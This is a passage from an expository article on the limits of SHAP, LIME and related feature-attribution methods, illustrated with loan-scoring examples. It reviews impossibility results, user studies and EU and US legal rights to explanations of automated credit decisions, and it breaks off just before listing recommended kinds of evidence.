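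Some of the models' agreement on predictions was agreement on the right answer. For one pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 when Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by correct answer. The gap between agreement on predictions and agreement on attributions narrowed when they took the correct answer into account, and it reversed for questions that both models got right. So the study is good evidence that matching predictions do not guarantee matching attributions, but weaker evidence about how large the gap usually is.

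Examining attention patterns, which show how much weight a model gives to each part of the text, did not solve the problem. The patterns were very similar across the open models, with a median squared correlation of 0.90, but one model's attention predicted almost nothing about which sentences influenced another model, with a median below 0.01.

Two models that gave the same output for every possible input, including inputs with sentences removed, would have identical attributions under this test. The same holds for LIME and marginal SHAP, apart from sampling noise, because they use only outputs. Differences in attribution therefore come from altered inputs on which the models disagree, which a comparison of predictions on ordinary inputs leaves out. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different models and distinguishes this problem from the one Krishna and colleagues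 studied, in which different explanation methods disagree about the same model.

### Must an explanation be wrong somewhere?

Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, people could use it instead of the model.

The exact trees built for random forests directly test this argument. On one dataset, a single tree with about 12 leaves gives the same class as a forest of ten trees for every possible input, so it is an explanation with no errors in its outputs. Rudin is right that nobody would then need the forest, but that doesn't make the explanation wrong.

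Rudin anticipates such cases and says that the original model would then have been interpretable all along. This preserves the claim that "explanations must be wrong" but limits it to models that have no readable equivalent, and it is often impossible to tell in advance which models those are. The ten-tree forest did not look readable until somebody computed the equivalent tree. On another dataset, the smallest exact tree has 890 leaves. Rudin's conclusion largely holds there, because any tree short enough to read would disagree with the model on some inputs.

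The argument also concerns explanations that imitate a whole model. A narrower statement can be entirely true without being able to replace the model. "Without your steady income, your score would have been 0.20" is correct for the loan applicant, but a lender could not use it to score other applicants. Marginal SHAP values, when calculated exactly, are likewise exact answers to a defined question. Such explanations are incomplete but not wrong, and Rudin's suggested terms, "summaries of predictions" or "trends", fit them well.

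People who can query the black box can run both models on the applicant in question and see whether the answers match. Rudin's other objection, that nobody knows which explanations are wrong, is therefore too pessimistic about outputs in such cases. But a single comparison can't show whether the two models reached the answer for the same reason. To learn that, people have to vary the applicant's features and compare the models again, including on combinations that no real applicant has.

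## What can SHAP and LIME scores not tell you?

Even SHAP values and LIME coefficients with no sampling error leave basic questions about a model unanswered. Suppose a second lender uses the formula

g = 0.10 + 0.50 x1 + 0.30 x2

and, like the first lender, approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more.

| Applicant | Score f | First lender | Score g | Second lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, no missed payments | 0.90 | approve | 0.90 | approve |
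| Steady income, missed payments | 0.40 | refuse | 0.60 | approve |
| No steady income, no missed payments | 0.20 | refuse | 0.40 | refuse |
| No steady income, missed payments | 0.10 | refuse | 0.10 | refuse |

The applicant in the top row scores 0.90 with both lenders. The SHAP values against the reference (0,0,0) are also the same for both: 0.50 for steady income, 0.30 for payment history and 0 for home ownership. But if the applicant misses a payment, the first lender will refuse the loan and the second will still approve it, a difference nobody could predict from the SHAP values.

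Marginal SHAP does separate these two models. With the whole population as background, it gives 0.30 and 0.20 for f but 0.25 and 0.15 for g. But it fails to separate other pairs. A model that gave the four rows scores of 0.90, 0.20, 0 and 0.50 would have the same average as f and the same marginal SHAP values for our applicant, yet it would approve people who have missed payments and no steady income.

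LIME with a very wide kernel gives slopes of 0.50 and 0.30 for both f and g. Its R² is 1 for g and 0.89 for f. From the lower R², a reader can tell that LIME's formula for f leaves something out, but not what.

### Questions that attributions leave to guesswork

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a whole class of methods has this problem. Their theorems cover methods with two properties:

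- **Complete:** the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline, which is the property called efficiency above.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of one-feature curves, the method explains each curve separately.

Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

In the theorems, the reader of an explanation chooses between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near a case. If the reader is interested in recourse, meaning what a refused applicant could do to get approved, the choice might be whether a slightly higher income raises or lowers that applicant's score. If the reader is checking for spurious features, which a model should not be using, the choice is whether the score responds to the feature near that case.

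Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule for choosing between two hypotheses can guarantee better results than guessing if it uses only complete and linear attributions and the model could be any member of a moderately rich class. The class must include models whose output can change direction close to the case, as a neural network's easily can. Better results here means a higher total of sensitivity, the chance of being right when one hypothesis is true, and specificity, the chance of being right when the other is. Guessing always gives a total of 100%, whether by tossing a coin (50% and 50%) or by always choosing the same answer (100% and 0%).

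For example, suppose two lenders score applicants on income alone and approve anyone who scores at least 0.75. Applicants' incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100,000. Lender A's score rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over that range. Lender B's score rises from 0.05 at zero income to 0.75 at 60,000, then falls to 0.55 at 100,000. The average score is 0.50 for both lenders.

| Income | Lender A | Lender B |
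|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.60, refuse | 0.75, approve |
| 70,000 | 0.70, refuse | 0.70, refuse |
| 80,000 | 0.80, approve | 0.65, refuse |

For an applicant who earns 70,000, any complete method must give income an attribution of 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 with both lenders. But earning 10,000 more would get the applicant a loan from lender A and lower their score with lender B. Adding more one-feature curves to the model doesn't help, because a linear method still explains the income curve separately.

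An attribution of zero is also ambiguous. For someone who earns 50,000, lender A's score is exactly average, so income gets an attribution of 0, even though each extra 1,000 would add 0.01 to the score. A reader looking for spurious features might wrongly conclude that lender A ignores income.

These are worst-case results, and few real lenders would penalise high incomes as lender B does. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight datasets, in which SHAP and integrated gradients often did little or no better than guessing.

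Their alternative is to decide exactly what to find out and then query the model. To find out whether an income of 80,000 would be enough, the lender can score a copy of the application with that income. For a broader question, such as whether any change within a certain range would lead to approval, the lender can try random changes. If at least 5% of the possible changes would work, 59 random queries have a 95% chance of finding one, however many features the model has. Refused applicants, however, can rarely query the lender's model themselves.

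The theorems do not cover LIME, because its coefficients need not add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues also leave conditional SHAP for future work. Being outside the theorems does not make either method safer. Conditional SHAP, for example, cannot distinguish the loan formula from the version that uses home ownership instead of income.

LIME's default bins can hide the direction of an effect. Suppose a third lender has the same curve as lender A except between 50,000 and 75,000, where the score falls from 0.75 to 0.50 instead of rising from 0.50 to 0.75. That range is one of LIME's four bins, and the average score in it is 0.625 for both lenders. LIME therefore gives an applicant who earns 62,500 the same coefficient for both lenders, although a small raise would help with lender A and hurt with the third lender.

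### What the reader already knows about the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask when an explanation adds anything to the prediction. They start with all the models a reader considers possible. The prediction rules out some of these, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions on other cases that was still possible given the prediction alone.

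By this definition, marginal SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. With continuous features, other people almost never share an exact value. A deep enough tree can therefore use tiny leaves to give any finite list of other people any scores without changing the applicant's SHAP values. This holds even if the reader sees explanations for many applicants.

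SHAP scores become informative once the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so it cannot give each person a different score if there are more than 2^K people.

The baseline of 0.10 and the SHAP values of 0.50, 0.30 and 0 are not enough to tell the two loan formulas, f and g, apart. But a reader who also knows that the model has no interactions can reconstruct g exactly and score every applicant with it. Günther and colleagues therefore recommend publishing information about the model's complexity alongside an explanation.

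They call an explanation "uninformative" if it rules out nothing with certainty, though it might still make some models less likely, a possibility they leave for future work. An "informative" explanation may rule out very little, so they regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

Some other kinds of explanation are informative even for very complex models. For example, if a lender tells an applicant the smallest change that would reverse a decision, the applicant learns that no smaller change would be enough. But most software searches for a nearby change without proving that it is the nearest.

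### Can an irrelevant feature outrank a relevant one?

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) raise a different objection in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, that SHAP can mislead about the prediction it explains. They judge it by a standard from logic, in which a set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that would lose this guarantee if any feature were removed from it. For our approved applicant, the only minimal sufficient set is steady income and no missed payments, so home ownership is irrelevant.

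*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes/no features, here called a and b. All four combinations are equally common, and the case to explain is in the top row.

| a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Whenever a is 1, the output is 1, so a is sufficient on its own and b is irrelevant. The SHAP values depend on the average output for each coalition, which is 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with a known, 1.25 with b known and 1 with both known.

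- Feature a adds 0.25 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.
- Feature b adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25.

SHAP therefore assigns no credit to the feature that guarantees the output and all of it to the feature that makes no difference once a is fixed.

To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the function's 16 inputs. Across all functions, this affected about 10% of inputs, and an irrelevant feature ranked first for 0.16%. In one such case, a decision tree, the irrelevant feature had a SHAP value of 0.17 and the three relevant ones had −0.12 each. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that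 an irrelevant feature can have the largest SHAP value for any number of features from four upwards. These results don't show how often this happens in practice, because the models people train are not a random selection of all possible functions.

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's rule but change the value function. A coalition is worth 1 if it is sufficient and 0 otherwise. In the example, a alone is worth 1 and b alone is worth 0, so a scores 1 and b scores 0. With this value function, a feature's score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

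Their software, nuSHAP, estimates the new scores by sampling. For complex models, checking every possible input would take too long, so it checks sufficiency only on a sample, such as the training data. On 11 datasets, they compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP, using an overlap measure from 0 to 1 that gives the highest ranks the most weight. The average overlap ranged from 0 for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits to 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools, which is too strong given the result for irises. A low overlap also doesn't show which ranking is more useful.

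### Replies to the logical objection

One reply is that SHAP and logical relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that it is unclear what a score could mean, without misleading people, if it gives zero to a crucial feature. But the SHAP values in the example have a clear meaning. Learning that b is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, while learning that a is 1 raises or lowers it by equal amounts, depending on whether we already know b, so a's SHAP value is zero. The example still shows that a SHAP value of zero does not necessarily mean "this feature did not matter".

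The result also depends on the value function. If we compare the case with the single reference (0,1) instead of the whole population, a gets −0.50 and b gets 0, which agrees with logical relevance. The critics accept this, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws "solely" to the choice of characteristic function, another name for the value function. So these papers have not refuted Shapley's rule itself, despite some of their titles.

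When the output is a number, a feature's relevance also depends on how large a change we choose to count as a different prediction. If 1.5 is close enough to 1, then fixing b at 1 also guarantees the prediction, so b becomes relevant and the corrected scores are 0.50 each.

The scores also depend on the choice of inputs. Suppose nuSHAP explained our applicant's approval using only past applicants. Home ownership and no missed payments would then be sufficient, because every past home owner had a steady income. The corrected scores would be 2/3 for payment history and 1/6 each for income and home ownership. The dispute over whether to use invented applicants therefore applies to the new value function too.

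Relevance also doesn't always match what people mean when they say a feature mattered. The lender in the earlier example judges older applicants by their savings and younger ones by their income. If an older applicant with both lost the income, the decision would not change. Income is still logically relevant, because savings and income together guarantee approval at any age.

The corrected scores can also be hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) shows why for scores that measure how much each fact in a database contributes to the answer to a query. If exactly the irrelevant facts score zero, computing the scores also reveals which facts are relevant. Computing them is therefore at least as hard as deciding relevance, which is intractable for some queries. The same reasoning applies to classifiers.

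The corrected scores distinguish the two lenders from the start of this section if we explain their decisions. For the first lender, income and payment history get 0.50 each. The second lender approves everyone with a steady income, so income gets 1 and payment history gets 0. Ordinary SHAP gives the same numbers when applied to the decisions with the reference (0,0,0), so the improvement here comes from explaining the decision instead of the score, not from the new value function. If we explain the exact score of 0.90, the corrected scores are 0.50 each for both lenders, and they no longer show that income adds more than payment history.

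### Interactions

The formulas f and g have the same SHAP values because SHAP splits the interaction in f equally between income and payment history. A single number per feature cannot show that two features have a joint effect. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, measure what is lost by switching on each subset of features and comparing the actual change in output with the sum of the subset's scores. For f, starting from (0,0,0), the result is:

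| Features switched on | Actual rise | Rise predicted by SHAP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| No missed payments | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The errors add up to 0.40, and no other pair of scores gives a smaller total. For example, scores of 0.30 and 0.10 would be right for each feature alone but 0.40 too low for both together.

You et al. proved a similar lower bound for sums of two products of features, and calculated that the smallest possible total error grows exponentially with the number of features. Part of this growth occurs because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. The bound comes from interactions between features, since the functions in the proof are products, and it would apply even if the features were independent, although You et al. attribute it to correlated features.

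One remedy is to report interactions separately. The interaction between features i and j, given a coalition S of other features, is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The interaction between income and payment history is 0.90 − 0.40 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.40 in f and 0.90 − 0.60 − 0.40 + 0.10 = 0 in g. When a model has other features, the Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over coalitions of them. TreeSHAP's interaction values are based on this index.

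| Effect | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income alone | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| No missed payments alone | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| The two together | 0.40 | 0 |

Our applicant can now work out that a missed payment would lower the score by 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 with the first lender and by 0.30 with the second. But a model with 30 features has 435 pairs, too many for most readers, and 4,060 groups of three whose joint effects the pairs do not capture. Interaction values also cannot distinguish lenders A and B, whose models have only one feature.

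Another remedy is to score groups of features. A polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups to bring the error to zero (proved by You et al.). For the loan formula, the groups are income, payment history and the two together, with scores of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.40.

Finding the right groups is harder when nobody knows the formula. The Sum-of-Parts system learns to select up to 20 groups for each image or text, with a fifth of the features in each group. It runs an existing neural network on each group separately and uses a weighted sum of the outputs as its prediction. The group scores therefore explain the new combined model exactly, but not the original network's prediction from the whole input. They also don't show how the features within a group work together.

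### Changing a feature in the world

SHAP and LIME show how a model's output changes when its inputs change, not what would happen if an applicant's life changed. Suppose an applicant at (0,0,0) finds a steady job. The first lender's score rises from 0.10 to 0.40 when the lender updates the income entry. But if the job also helps the applicant pay every bill on time, the score may eventually reach 0.90. Income's attribution leaves out this indirect effect, which only causal Shapley values would include.

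A higher score doesn't necessarily mean the applicant has become more likely to repay. If the lender used the altered formula, with home ownership in place of income, SHAP would correctly give home ownership 0.50 against the reference (0,0,0). An applicant without a steady income could then raise their score by becoming joint owner of a relative's house, without becoming more likely to repay.

A feature can even have a large attribution when it is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a lender records each applicant's pay last month and, separately, any one-off bonus included in it, but only usual pay affects repayment. A good model would subtract the bonus from last month's pay. A large bonus would then get a negative SHAP value, even though bonuses are unrelated to repayment and the model uses them only to work out usual pay. A reader might wrongly conclude that people who receive bonuses are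 worse borrowers.

Such mistakes are more dangerous in medicine. Günther and colleagues warn that a doctor may read SHAP values as a guide to what treating the highlighted feature would do for a patient. The random forest that rated patients with a fungal nail infection as less likely to develop diabetes shows the danger. An attribution that credited the infection with lowering the risk would describe the forest correctly, but the infection doesn't protect anyone from diabetes. Doctors need an experiment or well-supported assumptions about cause and effect to learn what a treatment would do, and an attribution provides neither.

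### What the scores are good for

Günther and colleagues still consider local explanations a helpful heuristic for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. For example, LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier showed that the model relied on email headers.

SHAP values also account exactly for the difference between a prediction and a stated reference, and for some models they show much more. If a model is a sum of one-feature curves, the marginal SHAP value of a feature is the height of its curve minus the curve's average. Plotting these values for many applicants traces the curve's shape. For lender B, the plot would show that the score falls once the feature exceeds 60,000, which the single attribution of 0.20 did not show. The reader still has to assume that the curve does nothing unexpected between the plotted points.

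## Do these explanations help the people who receive them?

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still not help its reader. To find out, researchers have to show it to people and see what they do with it. The researchers who developed LIME, SHAP and one surrogate-tree method all ran such experiments. Their results are encouraging, but the tasks suited their methods, and studies with stricter controls have found less benefit. Refused loan applicants also have legal rights to an explanation, and a list of attributions may not satisfy those rights.

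### Spotting a bad classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues trained two versions of a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, one on the original posts and one on a cleaned set that left out many of the words that would be useless for classifying text from elsewhere. For example, "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, but it appears in 22% of the original training posts, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. They tested both versions on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects.

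| Training posts | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who relied on test accuracy would choose the wrong classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which classifier would do better in the real world. The workers knew a little about religion but were not machine-learning experts. They saw up to six posts, with up to six influential words highlighted for each classifier.

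Four groups of 100 workers tried to identify the better classifier using words shown to them for a set of posts. The words came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removes words one at a time, and the posts were chosen either at random or by submodular pick. All four groups did well, and the group that saw LIME's words for posts chosen by submodular pick did best.

No group saw the posts without explanations, so the study cannot show how much the explanations helped. The simpler method also worked well, which suggests that much of the benefit came from seeing any reasonable list of influential words. The flaw was easy to recognise because "Posting" is plainly not a religious term. A loan officer who learns that a model relies on income cannot as easily tell whether it uses income in the right way.

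In a second experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people saw ten explanations, each containing ten words, and for each person the researchers retrained the classifier without the words that person had marked. Five new people then repeated the process on each of the ten new classifiers, and five more on each of the next 50, which produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know that those pages existed. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average.

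With submodular pick, the workers removed an average of 200 words, 174 of which were selected by at least half of the workers. This agreement suggests that they were not deleting words at random. But again there was no comparison group, such as people who deleted words from a plain list of the most common ones. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and failed to notice its serious problems, which is some evidence that raw examples are not enough.

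"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also tests explanations on a simulated user. The experiment used ten added meaningless features that were linked to the class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. It compared pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy was almost identical but whose test accuracy differed by at least five percentage points. The simulated user distrusted every meaningless feature that appeared in an explanation and chose the forest that relied on them less. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick led to the more accurate forest more often than the other methods did. This shows that the explanations contained the information needed to choose between the forests, but real users may not know which features to distrust.

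### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs to distinguish wolves from huskies, choosing the photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labels pictures as huskies or wolves. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

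| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change in the second row is large, and a second look at the pictures probably doesn't explain all of it. But some of it may have come from that second look, or from being asked the same question twice. A control group that saw the pictures twice without explanations would have separated these effects from the effect of the explanations.

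The fall in trust is harder to interpret, because the students judged only a bad classifier. Someone who becomes suspicious of every model after seeing an explanation would also have given the right answer. To show that explanations help people judge models, the experiment would also have needed a good classifier in which the students' trust did not fall.

### Dividing credit as people do

Lundberg and Lee tested whether SHAP values match the way people give credit. They described a sickness score to 30 Mechanical Turk workers. The score is 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. The workers had to divide a score of 2 between the two symptoms. SHAP averages each symptom's effect over the two orders in which the symptoms can be added. The first symptom adds 5 and the second takes away 3, so each gets 1.

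Another 52 people read about three men whose joint earnings depended on the best score among them. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so they earned $5. Either of the first two could have earned the first $4, so SHAP splits it equally between them. It gives the last dollar to the best performer, so the shares are $3, $2 and $0. In both settings, people's answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks.

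This is evidence that people find Shapley's rule natural for dividing a total, which is what it was designed to do, but it is not evidence of fidelity. In the sickness score example, a reader who sees +1 for the cough may expect the score to fall once the cough is gone, but it would rise from 2 to 5. LIME with the σ = 1 kernel would give each symptom about −0.85, which looks odd as a share of the score but has the right sign for predicting the effect of curing the cough.

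### Reading trees and rules

Bastani and colleagues tested whether people could read their surrogate trees. They showed 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning two imitations of the diabetes forest: a tree with 31 nodes and a shorter rule list. A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which each applies only if no earlier one did. The students answered five questions about each imitation, such as how it would classify a particular patient.

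The students did at least as well with the tree as with the rule list on every question, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02). One question about the rule list required them to realise that only its first three lines mattered for patients who took arthritis medication. Only 65% answered it correctly, compared with 91% for the equivalent question about the tree. The difference was not significant for a smaller tree and a set of rules for balancing a pole on a cart.

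Bastani and colleagues also compared the correct readings of each surrogate with the forest itself, a check that the LIME and SHAP experiments lacked. On the four diabetes questions that allowed this comparison, the tree matched the forest all four times and the rule list matched it three times.

The study still tested only reading comprehension, among people trained to read such diagrams, and it compared two formats with each other instead of with no explanation. One question asked which patients a hospital should help to stop smoking to reduce their diabetes risk "according to the decision tree", which encouraged students to mistake the forest's predictions for the effects of treatment.

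### Better decisions or more reliance?

People who see explanations may make better decisions simply because they follow the model more often. Suppose loan officers decide 100 applications with the help of a model that classifies 80 of them correctly. There are only two possible decisions, so an officer who overrules a wrong prediction makes the right one.

| What the officers see | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Correct decisions | Model errors caught |
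|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 70% | 70% | 62 | 6 |
| An explanation that only raises trust | 90% | 90% | 74 | 2 |
| An explanation that helps to spot errors | 90% | 50% | 82 | 10 |

The explanation in the second row adds 12 correct decisions, although the officers catch fewer of the model's errors than before. They would have done even better, with 80 correct decisions, by approving whatever the model approved. The officers and the model together beat the model alone only in the third row. Researchers therefore need to include a group that sees predictions without explanations, and to report results separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

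*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites two experiments that compared people's performance with and without an explanation. In *A human-grounded evaluation of SHAP for alert processing*, people judged whether a classifier's alerts were correct, sometimes with SHAP values and sometimes without. The SHAP values influenced their reasoning, but their performance did not differ significantly. In *Manipulating and measuring model interpretability*, people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Those shown the model's short formula were better at predicting its estimates, but no better at judging when to follow them. They were also worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

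These results show that understanding a model better and making better decisions with it are separate outcomes, and the founding experiments mostly measured understanding. The results don't rule out that explanations sometimes help.

Expertise does not seem to solve the problem. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) reports earlier findings that data scientists tend to misuse and over-rely on SHAP and similar tools. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) cites a survey in which many data scientists trusted explanations too readily, especially those from widely used tools. The review adds that people who have spent a long time building a model are more inclined to accept an explanation that fits their existing beliefs. This is a particular risk with SHAP, because someone who expects income to matter will probably not ask which value function put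 it at the top.

Lawyers have had different difficulties with these explanations. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, describes research in which prospective users saw explanations based on LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, a method that highlights parts of an input. They were unsure how to interpret passages with some fragments marked as relevant, because lawyers are used to facts, evidence and chains of argument. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) used a questionnaire and interviews to ask legal experts about explanations of a credit decision. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information.

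### What a refused applicant can ask for

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that assesses creditworthiness, had rated her too low. Her credit score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. Another court then asked the EU Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

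The Court answered on 27 February 2025. Its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), sets out the main points:

- The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how.
- It could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in those data would have led to a different result.
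- Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.
- If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but the Court reads that phrase broadly. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, it held that a credit agency's score can count as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore cannot avoid the duty just by having an employee sign off on the outcome the score points to.

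Two newer EU laws go further in some respects. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one applies even if the decision is not fully automated.

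However, Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski argues that it does not apply to credit scoring because Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. Lenders have had to comply with the directive since 20 November 2026, and Article 18(8) applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Górski is probably right about most of the overlap, but the words "to the extent" mean an applicant could still use Article 86 for anything the directive does not cover.

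US law gives people no general right to an explanation. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that lenders could not avoid this duty by saying that their models were too complex to explain. The Bureau withdrew the guidance on 12 May 2025, but the Act still requires lenders to give reasons. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will also require explanations of consequential decisions.

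| Law | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The decision is based solely on automated processing | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and consequences |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks and its effect on the decision |
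| AI Act, Article 86 | The decision relies on a listed high-risk system and no other EU law gives the same right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses credit | Specific reasons |

### Would a list of SHAP values be enough?

The loan applicant with no missed payments, no steady income and no home scores 0.20, while the average is 0.40. The lender refuses the application.

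| Feature | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| No steady income | −0.30 | −0.14 |
| No missed payments | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| No home | 0 | −0.14 |
| Total | −0.20 | −0.20 |

A US lender that used marginal SHAP would give the lack of a steady income as its reason, which is specific and true. With conditional SHAP, it might add that the applicant does not own a home. That reason would be false, because the formula does not use home ownership. The same notice would fail the EU Court's test, since it would misinform the applicant about which data the lender used. The choice of value function can therefore determine whether a notice is lawful, although the applicant would see only a list of reasons.

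Even the marginal list is probably not enough in the EU. It shows which entries affected the score, but "−0.30" does not tell an applicant how the lender used their income or whether a steady income would have got them the loan. The lender could check the second point by changing the income to steady in a copy of the application and scoring it again. This applicant would then have scored 0.90 and got the loan. Telling them so takes fewer words than the list, needs no baseline, and is close to what the Court suggested.

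Averages over all applicants would be even less useful. In 2023, before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, an Amsterdam appeal court held that a company had to disclose only the overall weights of its factors, and an Austrian court took a similar view. These weights are the same for every applicant, so they seem unable to show one customer how a company used her data.

The judgment's requirements for a true black box are less clear. *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (Data Protection Report, 2025) notes that even a model's developers may not fully understand it, and that an explanation of one decision may be costly to produce and still only approximate. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) compared explanation methods with the requirements of several areas of European law and concluded that current methods do not fully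 meet those requirements, especially on fidelity.

Górski argues that even an accurate technical explanation may create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company complies on paper and the applicant learns nothing they can use. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how somebody reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. Judges have to give reasons for their decisions, but they don't have to describe what their neurons did. In his view, a lender should likewise set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and the argument that connects them to the refusal.

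A written justification would be easier to understand than a list of attributions, but it can be persuasive without being the real reason. Suppose a lender's model relied on home ownership in place of income. The lender could write a sensible letter about the applicant's lack of a steady income, and the applicant would have no way to know that the model never used income. The Court's words "actually applied" rule out such a letter, so the lender still needs to establish what the model did, even if the applicant receives only a few sentences of prose.

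### Challenging the decision

An applicant who thinks the refusal was a mistake needs evidence that the model's prediction was wrong. Some researchers have hoped that explanations would provide it. For example, if LIME shows that a higher income lowers the score, the applicant can object that this makes no sense.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove that such an objection does not establish that the model is wrong about the applicant. Suppose the applicant's intuition is correct, so that the true chance of repayment never falls as income rises. If LIME gives income a negative coefficient and its formula fits closely enough, the model must be wrong somewhere near the applicant, but it may still be right about the applicant.

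The two lenders who score on income alone show how this can happen. Suppose the true chance of repayment follows lender A's straight line, and an applicant who earns 70,000 applies to lender B. Around that income, lender B's score falls as income rises, when it should rise. It gives 0.65 to someone who earns 80,000, whose true chance is 0.80. But the two curves cross at 70,000, where both give 0.70, so lender B's score for this applicant is correct. Both lenders require 0.75, so lender B is also right to refuse the applicant.

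Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactual explanations and for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which a decision rarely changes. Their theorems do not cover SHAP, but the researchers expect their conclusion to extend to other methods. That seems likely, since marginal SHAP uses the model's outputs for inputs even further from the applicant's.

They recommend three other kinds of evidence:

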